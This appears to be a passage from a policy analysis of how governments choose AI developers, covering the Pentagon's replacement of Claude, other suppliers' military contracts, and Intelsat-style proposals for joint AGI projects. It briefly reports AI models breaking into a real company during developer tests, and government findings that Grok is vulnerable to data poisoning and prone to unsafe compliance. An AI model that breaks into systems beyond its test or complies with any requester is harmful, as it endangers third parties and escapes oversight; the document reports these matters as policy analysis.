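Anthropic's case rests on how predictable its limits were. It had banned the same two uses from the beginning and given up most of its other restrictions. In his public statement of February 26, Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads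 OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests that such limits don't make a supplier unusable, though who interprets them may matter a great deal.

The limits were clear in most cases but not in borderline ones, as the drone example shows. For those, the Pentagon could have kept a second model ready and still used Claude for everything else. Nobody can swap models during an attack, but the Pentagon could have kept Claude out of weapons systems altogether and used it to analyse documents.

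Anthropic's complaint about the size of the penalty is stronger still. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the agreement. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow. Lin gave that growth little weight because she had already blocked most of the measures. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

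Hegseth's order to contractors went furthest. Read literally, it would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The Pentagon conceded in court that no law authorised this.

A buyer may be tempted to impose a penalty this severe on a developer that has many other customers. Anthropic could give up $100 million a year without much difficulty, so the Pentagon needed a bigger threat if it wanted to change the company's mind. This reasoning is about bargaining power, and is not evidence that the penalty made any military system safer.

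The penalty could also make future screening less reliable. Anthropic told the Pentagon what it would refuse before the issue came up in an operation. Another supplier with similar doubts might see what happened to Anthropic and sign the "all lawful uses" term without mentioning them. Its staff might still object when the military asks for something they find unacceptable, and the Pentagon would then discover the problem during an operation. Refusing would put the supplier in breach of contract, which is some deterrent, but the Pentagon will still learn less about the remaining suppliers if it punishes those that state their limits.

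### Replacing Claude

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all of their systems and networks. He also told them to put the ban into current and future contracts.

Contractors had a harder job than the Pentagon in some ways, because many had built Claude into their own products. Their trade associations told Lin that the measures had disrupted work and that some members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. A separate article in the National Law Review advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, and to be careful about what they certify. A company could easily overlook Claude if one of its suppliers used the model to write code or answer queries.

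A replacement also had to be good enough and safe enough. For each new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers had run security tests and compared the model's answers with those of people and earlier models. They presumably had to test any other company's model in a similar way before relying on it.

The Pentagon still used Claude during the change. After the talks had collapsed, it relied on Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The National Security Agency, part of the same department, also began using Mythos around April, according to news reports cited by Lin.

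By September 10 the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. That left about a tenth still to move more than a week after the deadline. By early October the Pentagon had said it no longer used Anthropic's products. It had also removed them from Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and identify targets.

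Six or seven months is quick for replacing software in classified systems, so the Pentagon was less dependent on Anthropic than its threat to use the Defense Production Act had suggested. But the speed of the change is not evidence of how well the replacements work. If they make more mistakes in analysing intelligence, the public may not find out for years.

The Pentagon could have switched to other suppliers without the designation. The designation also let it force contractors to do the same, and served as a warning to other companies.

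### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Vanguard USA reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. Anthropic also repeated its objections about skipped procedures and retaliation.

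Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then, and the designation under section 4713 remained in force.

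Two days later, on the morning after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms prevented the military from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. These restrictions are considerably broader than the two refusals in the court record, so he may have been describing terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

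The interviewer also asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as saying it wasn't using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in the government's own software. In May he had described Mythos as a separate national security matter that officials were handling across the government.

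## How the US government admitted other AI suppliers

The Pentagon could drop Claude within months partly because it already had agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors. It announced OpenAI's first, DefenseScoop reported. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Elon Musk founded (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a prototype other transaction agreement, and OpenAI's took the same form.

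### What the 2025 contracts bought

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government blacked out large parts of many of the documents. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

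The suppliers also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which could brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy, tell it what to expect from future models and help it predict those models' risks. The suppliers were therefore helping the Pentagon decide what it would need next and judge how dangerous that might be.

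Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and had emphasised risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon had a good reason to ask the companies, because they know the most about their own next models. But it would need independent experts to judge which warnings were useful and which were meant to sell products.

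Sharing plans with several suppliers also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year and a 2 percent chance of leaking the plans. With three suppliers, the buyer has only a 0.1 percent chance of losing all of them, but a 5.9 percent chance of at least one leak. The first figure is right only if suppliers withdraw for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful here because OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If one refuses an order, the other may too.

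### Terms for classified networks

Until February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). That month, xAI agreed to supply its model, Grok. OpenAI signed an agreement on February 27, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and Google followed in April.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced a longer list of suppliers. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy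 their AI* (2026).

Not all eight companies had contracts yet, and the Pentagon didn't disclose what it was paying. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nobody outside the company could therefore have compared its capability with that of the others. This matters little if the Pentagon tests Reflection's model before using it, but the agreement is not evidence that the company can build a capable one.

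The public knows some suppliers' terms much better than others:

| Supplier | Permitted uses | Limits | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons, other high-stakes decisions | Contract text that OpenAI published |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Similar aims on surveillance and weapons, but no veto | Unnamed sources |
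| xAI | All lawful uses | Not public | News reports |
| Nvidia | Not public | Use must respect civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law | One unnamed source |

The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) is the source for Nvidia's terms. It also quotes Michael as saying guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract clause under which the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban applied whether or not the law required human control. This difference in wording may be why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits after rejecting Anthropic's, since OpenAI's leave many hard cases to the government's rules.

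OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen it. But in the clause OpenAI published, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date, so government lawyers could argue that "applicable law" means the law at the time of use.

On March 2, the company strengthened the contract's language on surveillance. The contract now rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. This seems to forbid searching a commercial database of people's movements for an American suspect. It is less clear whether the contract forbids searching for a foreign suspect when the search also exposes what thousands of Americans were doing. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use the service.

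OpenAI also relies on how it supplies the model, which runs in the cloud behind filters that OpenAI controls, with the involvement of OpenAI staff who have security clearances. OpenAI says it can therefore check for itself whether the military respects the limits, which Anthropic could not do. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost contact, but a model in the cloud could control a drone with a working connection.

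The Intercept obtained an amendment dated February 27 that lets OpenAI engineers work with combat commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so the public can't tell whether those engineers could stop a use they thought was forbidden. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this isn't evidence that those companies agreed to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

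The terms OpenAI signed are also disputed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that one version of the contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft that the government released by mistake. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate.

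Nobody has publicly settled which account is right. But even in OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording and OpenAI rejected it. If so, the Pentagon accepted at least one refusal without punishing the supplier.

Google gave up more control, if the reports are accurate. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the reports began with one person who spoke to The Information. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* says Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and cannot veto lawful operational decisions. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a source confirmed the "all lawful use" term. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the contract's limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

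Google still turned down some military work. In February it left a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. A supplier that drops out before it has a contract causes the buyer far less trouble than one that objects during an operation. But a supplier that leaves early can also keep its reasons private, so the buyer may learn less about what else it would refuse.

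Nvidia offers a different kind of assurance because customers can inspect and modify its open Nemotron models. If a model refused a task, the Pentagon could try to change its own copy without asking Nvidia, so it would have less reason to fear a dispute like the one it had with Anthropic. However, an adversary could study the same model for weaknesses.

### The objections to Grok

Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) notes that the announcement came days after an international outcry over Grok generating sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator was investigating it.

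Some officials had more specific concerns about using it in government. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published four days after news of xAI's classified agreement. It describes several warnings:

- In November 2024 the NSA reviewed several models and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude.
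- During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok. It was concerned about weak safety guardrails, training data that was hard to trace and too little effort by xAI to attack its own model in search of flaws.
- More recent government testing found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on.
- A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, reported that Grok showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".
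- Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, left in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos on Grok's problems.

Most of this account comes from people the Journal doesn't name. Johnson's departure is public, but when the Journal asked him about it, he pointed only to a farewell post praising his team. Futurism, which relays an earlier part of the Journal's report, says the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the GSA.

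Two officials responded on the record, but neither addressed the reported test results. Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", apparently meaning in the catalogue from which agencies buy. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department was "excited" to have xAI and looked forward to using Grok. Musk and xAI did not reply to the Journal, though xAI had limited Grok's image tools to paying customers in January.

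The Pentagon could have made a better defence by pointing out that the NSA review was about 15 months old when xAI signed the classified agreement, and that AI models change a great deal in that time. It could also have argued that the GSA's finding concerned "unguarded configurations", which may behave worse than the version the military uses. According to people familiar with official discussions, Grok was also good at imitating an adversary in war games.

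These points would justify a new test, but they don't show that Grok would pass it. The report of data poisoning was recent, and the GSA's concern about excessive compliance matters especially for a buyer that had reportedly asked another supplier for minimal refusals. A model that does whatever its user asks will seem more cooperative, but it may comply just as readily with an intruder who gains access to it.

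xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" term, but Anthropic had not. The Pentagon seems to have valued that willingness more than either Grok's performance or the security warnings. There is little evidence that it accepted these risks to get the most capable model. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that he didn't think Grok and Claude performed equally well across the capabilities the military needs.

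Groves also overruled security officers when he cleared Oppenheimer, but he read their evidence first and recorded his decision in a signed order. It isn't known whether Hegseth read the NSA's review or why he thought the warnings didn't matter.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned both Grok's safety and how xAI had won its first contract. In a letter quoted by DefenseScoop, she said the Pentagon had made the award "under questionable circumstances". Musk had led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive until May 2025, less than two months before the award. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on March 15, citing an NBC News report in which a former defence employee claimed that xAI was a late addition to the group.

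She asked for the agreement itself and for the Pentagon's communications with Musk and his employees. She also asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it would test any other purchase, and what it had done about the concerns at the NSA and the GSA. She set a deadline of March 30, but no public answer is known. The late addition and the founder's connections are good reasons to ask for those records, but they don't prove that anyone did xAI a favour.

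Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes a letter in which more than 30 organisations asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies.

The Pentagon went ahead and put a version called Grok for Government on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, for tasks such as market research and managing supplies, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*. In June the government disclosed in court filings that the military had also used Grok inside Maven, the targeting software, during the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. This shows that the military trusted Grok with serious work, but not how much Grok contributed or how often it was wrong.

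### What the written rules check

Civilian agencies now have a standard contract clause for buying language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes how the GSA narrowed it over six months. The first draft, in March 2026, broadly restricted components that foreign entities had developed or controlled, and companies objected. A second draft in June relaxed some of those restrictions but still applied whenever a language model processed government data, even if a contractor only used the model to help with other work.

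The final text of September 28 applies only when a language model is a material part of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. It covers new solicitations from October 19. Suppliers keep ownership of their models, but generally can't use government data to improve them for other customers. They must delete data securely, let the government move its data elsewhere, and report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect the data.

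A supplier must also pass on some of these duties to subcontractors that handle government data. It must still choose and oversee them carefully, but it can sometimes rely on their own written assurances. This makes compliance cheaper, but the reliability of an assurance depends on how well it was checked. Irregular's customers, for example, could presumably have obtained a written promise that its test environment was closed, but the promise alone would not have shown that it was.

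The clause would not normally apply to the Pentagon agreements described above, because they are "other transactions", which fall outside the standard purchasing rules. The Pentagon has to negotiate similar protections itself, and much of what it negotiated is secret.

Separate rules cover political bias. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy language models that put truth first and are ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office has issued requirements for writing this into contracts. In November 2026 the Pentagon had its own new guidance on buying unbiased AI. Lyskawa (2026) reports that the guidance is worded so broadly that officials could apply it unevenly, and that it might deter smaller companies from competing.

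Whether a model's answers are neutral is a different question from whether its developer is trustworthy. A company could train a perfectly even-handed model and leave its weights on a poorly protected server. Of the three parts of trustworthiness, the written requirements deal mainly with security:

| Part of trustworthiness | What the government asks for | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Clearances for people and companies that do classified work | Background checks, which don't reveal what a company wants from the work |
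| Security and care | Protection of data, secure deletion, prompt reports of incidents | Partly from suppliers' own documents and reports |
| Willingness to serve | Acceptance of "all lawful uses"; data the government can move to another supplier | Mostly from what happens when the two sides disagree |

The government barely tests suppliers' aims. No check could fully establish what they are, but the government could at least ask who controls the company, what else it plans to do with the technology, and whether anyone outside it can block a change of purpose. ARIA asked applicants similar questions for an £18m award, about an eighth of the Pentagon's $200 million ceiling.

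Care is easier to test, but the government needs people to do the testing. Khlaaf objected to the 2025 awards partly because the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees its operational tests. She argues in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check commercial systems, because much of that data belongs to the suppliers. GAO has also reported a shortage of AI expertise in agencies, which makes it harder for them to judge a supplier's answers.

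Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require thorough verification of military AI before any award, Axios reports. Such verification would have been useful for Grok, but it would slow purchasing. Officials would also have to repeat the tests as models change, because a test of a model's first version is little guide to how its third will behave.

### After the summer's break-ins

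In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed break-ins by AI models during tests. It is unclear whether these incidents changed any supplier's eligibility for government work. In September, Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, complained that the same technology was informing Pentagon decisions. If she was right, the incidents had not ended its military use by then.

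The GSA published its final clause a few weeks later, but the duty to report incidents may not cover a case like this. That duty depends on whether government data might be affected, and a model that attacks a private company during its developer's own test may never access government data.

A strict rule would also have been hard to apply. If the government had excluded every developer whose model broke into a real company during testing, only xAI would have remained of the five American frontier developers. The rule would have been a poor measure of safety, because a developer that rarely tests its models' hacking abilities has fewer chances for such an accident. The government would do better to look at why the test went wrong, how quickly the developer reported it and what changed afterwards.

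### The Pentagon as a customer

Suppliers also decide whether they trust the buyer. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies of different sizes, ages and levels of defence experience, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. He found that AI companies considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting process.

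Companies preferred contracts that the Pentagon awarded quickly and that both sides could negotiate and revise as the work progressed. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no equivalent in commercial business. Bowne therefore recommended wider use of other transactions, the kind of agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic received in 2025. These agreements make it easier to attract a developer with plenty of other customers, but as GAO warned, they can mean less oversight.

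The survey is a limited guide to frontier developers. Bowne was a lawyer in the US armed forces, so people who disliked the military may have been less willing to take part or to speak frankly. He also finished his thesis in February 2023, before the Pentagon had contracts with any of these companies for frontier models. When he asked companies whether they worried that defence work would harm their business or image, executives might have thought of staff protests or months of paperwork, but probably not of a public order telling every military contractor to stop doing business with their company.

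## Choosing a developer for a joint government project

In the cases so far, one government or funder chose the developer. If several governments paid for an AI system together, they would have to agree on a developer and also trust one another. The Dutch government, for example, might trust an American company's engineers but still fear that the US government would take over the project once it succeeded.

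Proposals for joint frontier AI projects draw on older technologies. One proposal copies much of its design from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite communications network.

### Intelsat and the company that ran it

Intelsat's members invested in the satellites, paid to use them and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to the inventions and technical data. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, and the United States received 60.1 percent of the votes.

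The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required members to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority could decide ordinary matters, so the United States could outvote everyone else. But 14 kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite type and the approval of contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members.

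For some of these decisions, including contracts for the first satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them. The European members could therefore delay a contract for two months, but they couldn't stop it if those three countries sided with the United States. The allies also couldn't award a contract that the United States opposed, because together they had only 39.9 points.

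The members hired an American company, COMSAT, to manage the system. COMSAT (1978) describes itself as a privately owned corporation that Congress had assigned to set up a global network with other countries. Telephone companies held half of its shares and the public held the rest. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors.

COMSAT also represented the United States on the committee that supervised the manager, so it cast 60.1 percent of the votes on its own work. The treaty limited this conflict of interest slightly by making COMSAT's pay as manager one of the 14 important decisions, which needed some support from other members.

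COMSAT took competitive bids for the engineering work, and the treaty required it to buy the best equipment at the best price. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, it also had to try to spread the work among members' countries, roughly in proportion to what each had invested. A French company with a slightly worse satellite had no claim to a contract just because France had paid its share. This protected quality, but countries with weaker space industries got less work. The other members also had no say over who built the first satellite, because COMSAT had ordered it before they signed the treaty.

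The third generation of satellites shows how hard the choice could be even with competition. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with David C. Acheson* (1985), Acheson recalled that Hughes had built the first two generations and fought hard to keep the work. COMSAT chose TRW instead. Acheson, who became COMSAT's general counsel in 1967, thought the managers had made the choice before he arrived, and he didn't know their reasons.

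Part of TRW's pay depended on how well the satellites performed in orbit, and COMSAT's engineers were satisfied with its plan for testing them. The satellites still had failures the tests were meant to prevent. Acheson suspected, though he admitted he was speculating, that the engineers had underestimated how much a bearing in the antenna would change shape with the sun on one side. If he was right, paying by results could not have helped much, because neither the buyer nor the contractor had foreseen the fault.

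COMSAT had another problem with its owners. AT&T, the American telephone company, held COMSAT stock and bought its satellite services, but also laid undersea cables that competed with them. Acheson said AT&T's directors on COMSAT's board were careful about this conflict. But outside the boardroom, the telephone companies urged European governments to fill the cables before the satellites. COMSAT's managers hesitated for three or four years over whether to push AT&T out, partly because they wanted it to lease their planned domestic satellites.

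A joint AI project could easily face the same problem. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, so a project that hired Anthropic would have to decide how much to let Google learn about the work.

Intelsat achieved its main aim, with satellites covering every continent by 1969. The United States had accepted in 1964 that its strong position was temporary. Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, its share of the vote was capped at 40 percent, and COMSAT gave up managing the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

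### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this design to AI. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, expects many of the details to be wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make advanced chips.

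The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be and own the resulting models. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project.

Forethought divides the project's equity into four parts:

- The United States gets 52 percent.
- The other eight founders share 15 percent.
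- Countries in good standing, which have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked members, share 10 percent.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Votes depend on equity, but only countries can vote, so equity that companies buy doesn't count towards the total. In the draft treaty at the end of the proposal, the choice of company is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. With 52 votes out of 100, the United States would need support from others. But if companies bought all 23 percent, only 77 votes would remain, and the United States would hold just over two-thirds of them.

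It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft treaty would give only members influence over decisions. The table shows the American share of the vote under both readings.

| Who has bought the 23 percent | US share if countries in good standing vote | US share if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |
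| Half companies, half countries | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |

The first row is probably the most important. The project would sell this equity gradually to pay for successive training runs, but it would need a developer before the first one. The United States could therefore choose the original developer on its own, even if other countries later bought every available share.

Under the main proposal, at least two-thirds of the founders must also agree to any major decision, a safeguard that the draft treaty omits. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five of the others, however many votes it had. But the main proposal does not include the choice of company in its examples of major decisions. The allies can be sure of a say only if the final treaty combines the two documents, naming the choice of company as a major decision and requiring two-thirds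 of the founders to agree to it.

Intelsat's rule would avoid this problem. It required 12.5 points in addition to the largest member's own votes, so no member could ever meet it alone. Under this rule, the United States would need support from countries holding half of the other 25 points at the start of MacAskill's project.

Even with the founders' consent, the allies could only reject a company. The other shareholders would have at most 48 votes, so they could not hire a developer that the United States opposed. If the United States insisted on one company and four founders rejected it, the project would have no developer. Intelsat's 60-day rule made such a deadlock less likely, and MacAskill's plan has no equivalent rule.

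#### The companies that lose

A company that wasn't hired could continue to sell its existing products and train smaller models. It would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, and would have to accept oversight to show that the new model couldn't do much of the work of AI research. It could also buy equity in the project, which would give it a share of the winner's success and in theory reduce the incentive to race.

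The chosen company would get no automatic share of the profits, although it could buy equity too. Forethought doesn't specify how the project would pay the company. A flat fee would be safer than usual because the project would own the model, but a leading developer has little reason to give up ownership of its best work for a fee. The ban on outside training might persuade it, since it would have no other way to stay at the frontier. A contractor that joins for this reason may try to recover its independence later, so a buyer should be cautious.

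The ban would also make the first choice very hard to reverse. COMSAT could switch from Hughes to TRW because both companies could build satellites. If the AI project's developer proved unsatisfactory after three years, the rejected companies would have spent that time away from frontier training, and many of their best researchers might have left. Hiring two companies at the start would give the project an alternative but also create more places where a leak could happen.

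#### What the allies get

The United States could decide everything except major questions by itself, so the allies would have good reason to ask what they were paying for. MacAskill replies that they would probably get even less from an American government project or a private American company. He also thinks the United States wouldn't accept a smaller share of the votes.

The plan gives the allies some protection besides votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the centres. If technically possible, the project would also split each model's encrypted weights among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

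These measures would work better against a government that seized the stored weights than against a careless or dishonest developer. The developer's computers have to use the weights to train or run the model, so some of its employees could still steal a copy unless special hardware hid the weights from them. The project would have to vet those employees as carefully as the Army vetted its scientists at Los Alamos.

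It is harder to judge whether the United States would agree. It already has the leading companies, so it needs the allies less for engineering than for equipment, money and talent. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers currently can't replace, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power. Forethought points out that the United States had no comparable dependence on its allies for satellite technology. But the allies' greater bargaining power could slow negotiations, because each would have more reason to hold out for a better deal.

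Timing is another concern for the allies. Intelsat's members renegotiated after a few years, but MacAskill's draft postpones the permanent agreement until five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes first. The project would therefore choose its developer, and probably finish building AGI, under the interim terms, which favour the United States most.

### Letting investors own the developers

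In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that governments may not need to choose a contractor. Instead, investors around the world, including foreign governments, would buy shares in the companies building AGI. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate those companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", since several leading AI companies are already open to some outside investors.

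Bostrom's model has two versions, which differ greatly in who picks the developer. In one, several companies compete, and customers and investors determine which of them grow. In the other, a single company leads. The government could subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips, waive competition law so that it could buy those competitors, or refuse to license anyone else. A government that did this would be choosing a developer as much as if it had awarded a contract, even though private investors owned the company. Bostrom doesn't say which version is better.

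Shareholders receive the profits, which governments can tax. But a share of the profits doesn't have to come with an equal share of the votes. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose 90 percent of shares are in the first class, 9 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. The first class would get 90 percent of the profits and less than 8 percent of the votes, while the third would get 1 percent of the profits and about 85 percent of the votes.

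He would prefer profits and votes to be widely distributed, but he also suggests that founders and other key parties could hold the shares with the most votes. The second and third classes of shares could be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Foreign investors who bought ordinary shares might then have little influence over the company. Anthropic's public shareholders are already in a milder version of this position, since its founders control a small majority of the general vote.

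Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer to the world than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's stocks scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population.

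This comparison is less favourable to Bostrom's model than it looks. It uses ownership to measure influence as well as money, but special voting shares would make influence much more concentrated than ownership. It also leaves out who gains and who loses. A poor American would have an equal stake in the national project and possibly no stake in Bostrom's companies, while a rich investor in Singapore could own shares in the companies but would have no stake in the national project.

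The person who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first round objected instead to a plan that would legitimise huge rewards for founders and early investors, who in their view had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that governments shouldn't confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules, but could tax very large gains more heavily. Such a tax would recover some of the money, but it wouldn't change who had controlled the companies while they made their most dangerous decisions.

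#### Can investors trust the host government?

Bostrom's model depends on investors believing that the host government won't take over a successful company. He expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to oppose any attempt. The companies could also keep some data centres abroad and install remote switches that a group of foreign countries could use together to halt the American ones. Above all, he thinks established property law would protect investors better than an untested international body.

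The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence on both sides. Anthropic had large American shareholders, including Google and Amazon, but their investment didn't stop Hegseth from excluding it. The courts gave it partial protection, but in those cases the government wasn't trying to seize the whole company. A foreign investor would reasonably want stronger guarantees than a promise from the current president.

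Rival governments may also decide that shares are a poor substitute for an AI system of their own. Washington could ban China from buying an American developer's best models even if China owned a large stake in the company. Bostrom accepts that this would keep rivals building their own systems, but argues that they would have even more reason to do so if the alternative were an American government project they couldn't invest in. This seems right, but it supports only the claim that letting rivals own shares would reduce the race slightly.

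In the version with several developers, companies that investors neglect can keep working. They may struggle to raise money, but no committee can end their frontier research by giving the contract to someone else. With one leading company, they might have to sell themselves to it or lose access to the chips they need. Many practical advantages of open investment, including the chance to replace a bad developer, would then disappear.

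### An American-led partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States would lead and its allies and AI companies would share the cost. His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, which has one main contractor and subcontractors from several participating countries. Allies in a higher tier contribute more money in return for better access to the technology and the right to bid for more work.

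The US government would make most of the decisions, probably including the choice of main contractor, although Belfield doesn't describe a selection procedure. The allies could comment, and could leave if dissatisfied, but they would have no formal vote. He thinks the US would reject an arrangement that let other countries outvote it or cause a deadlock.

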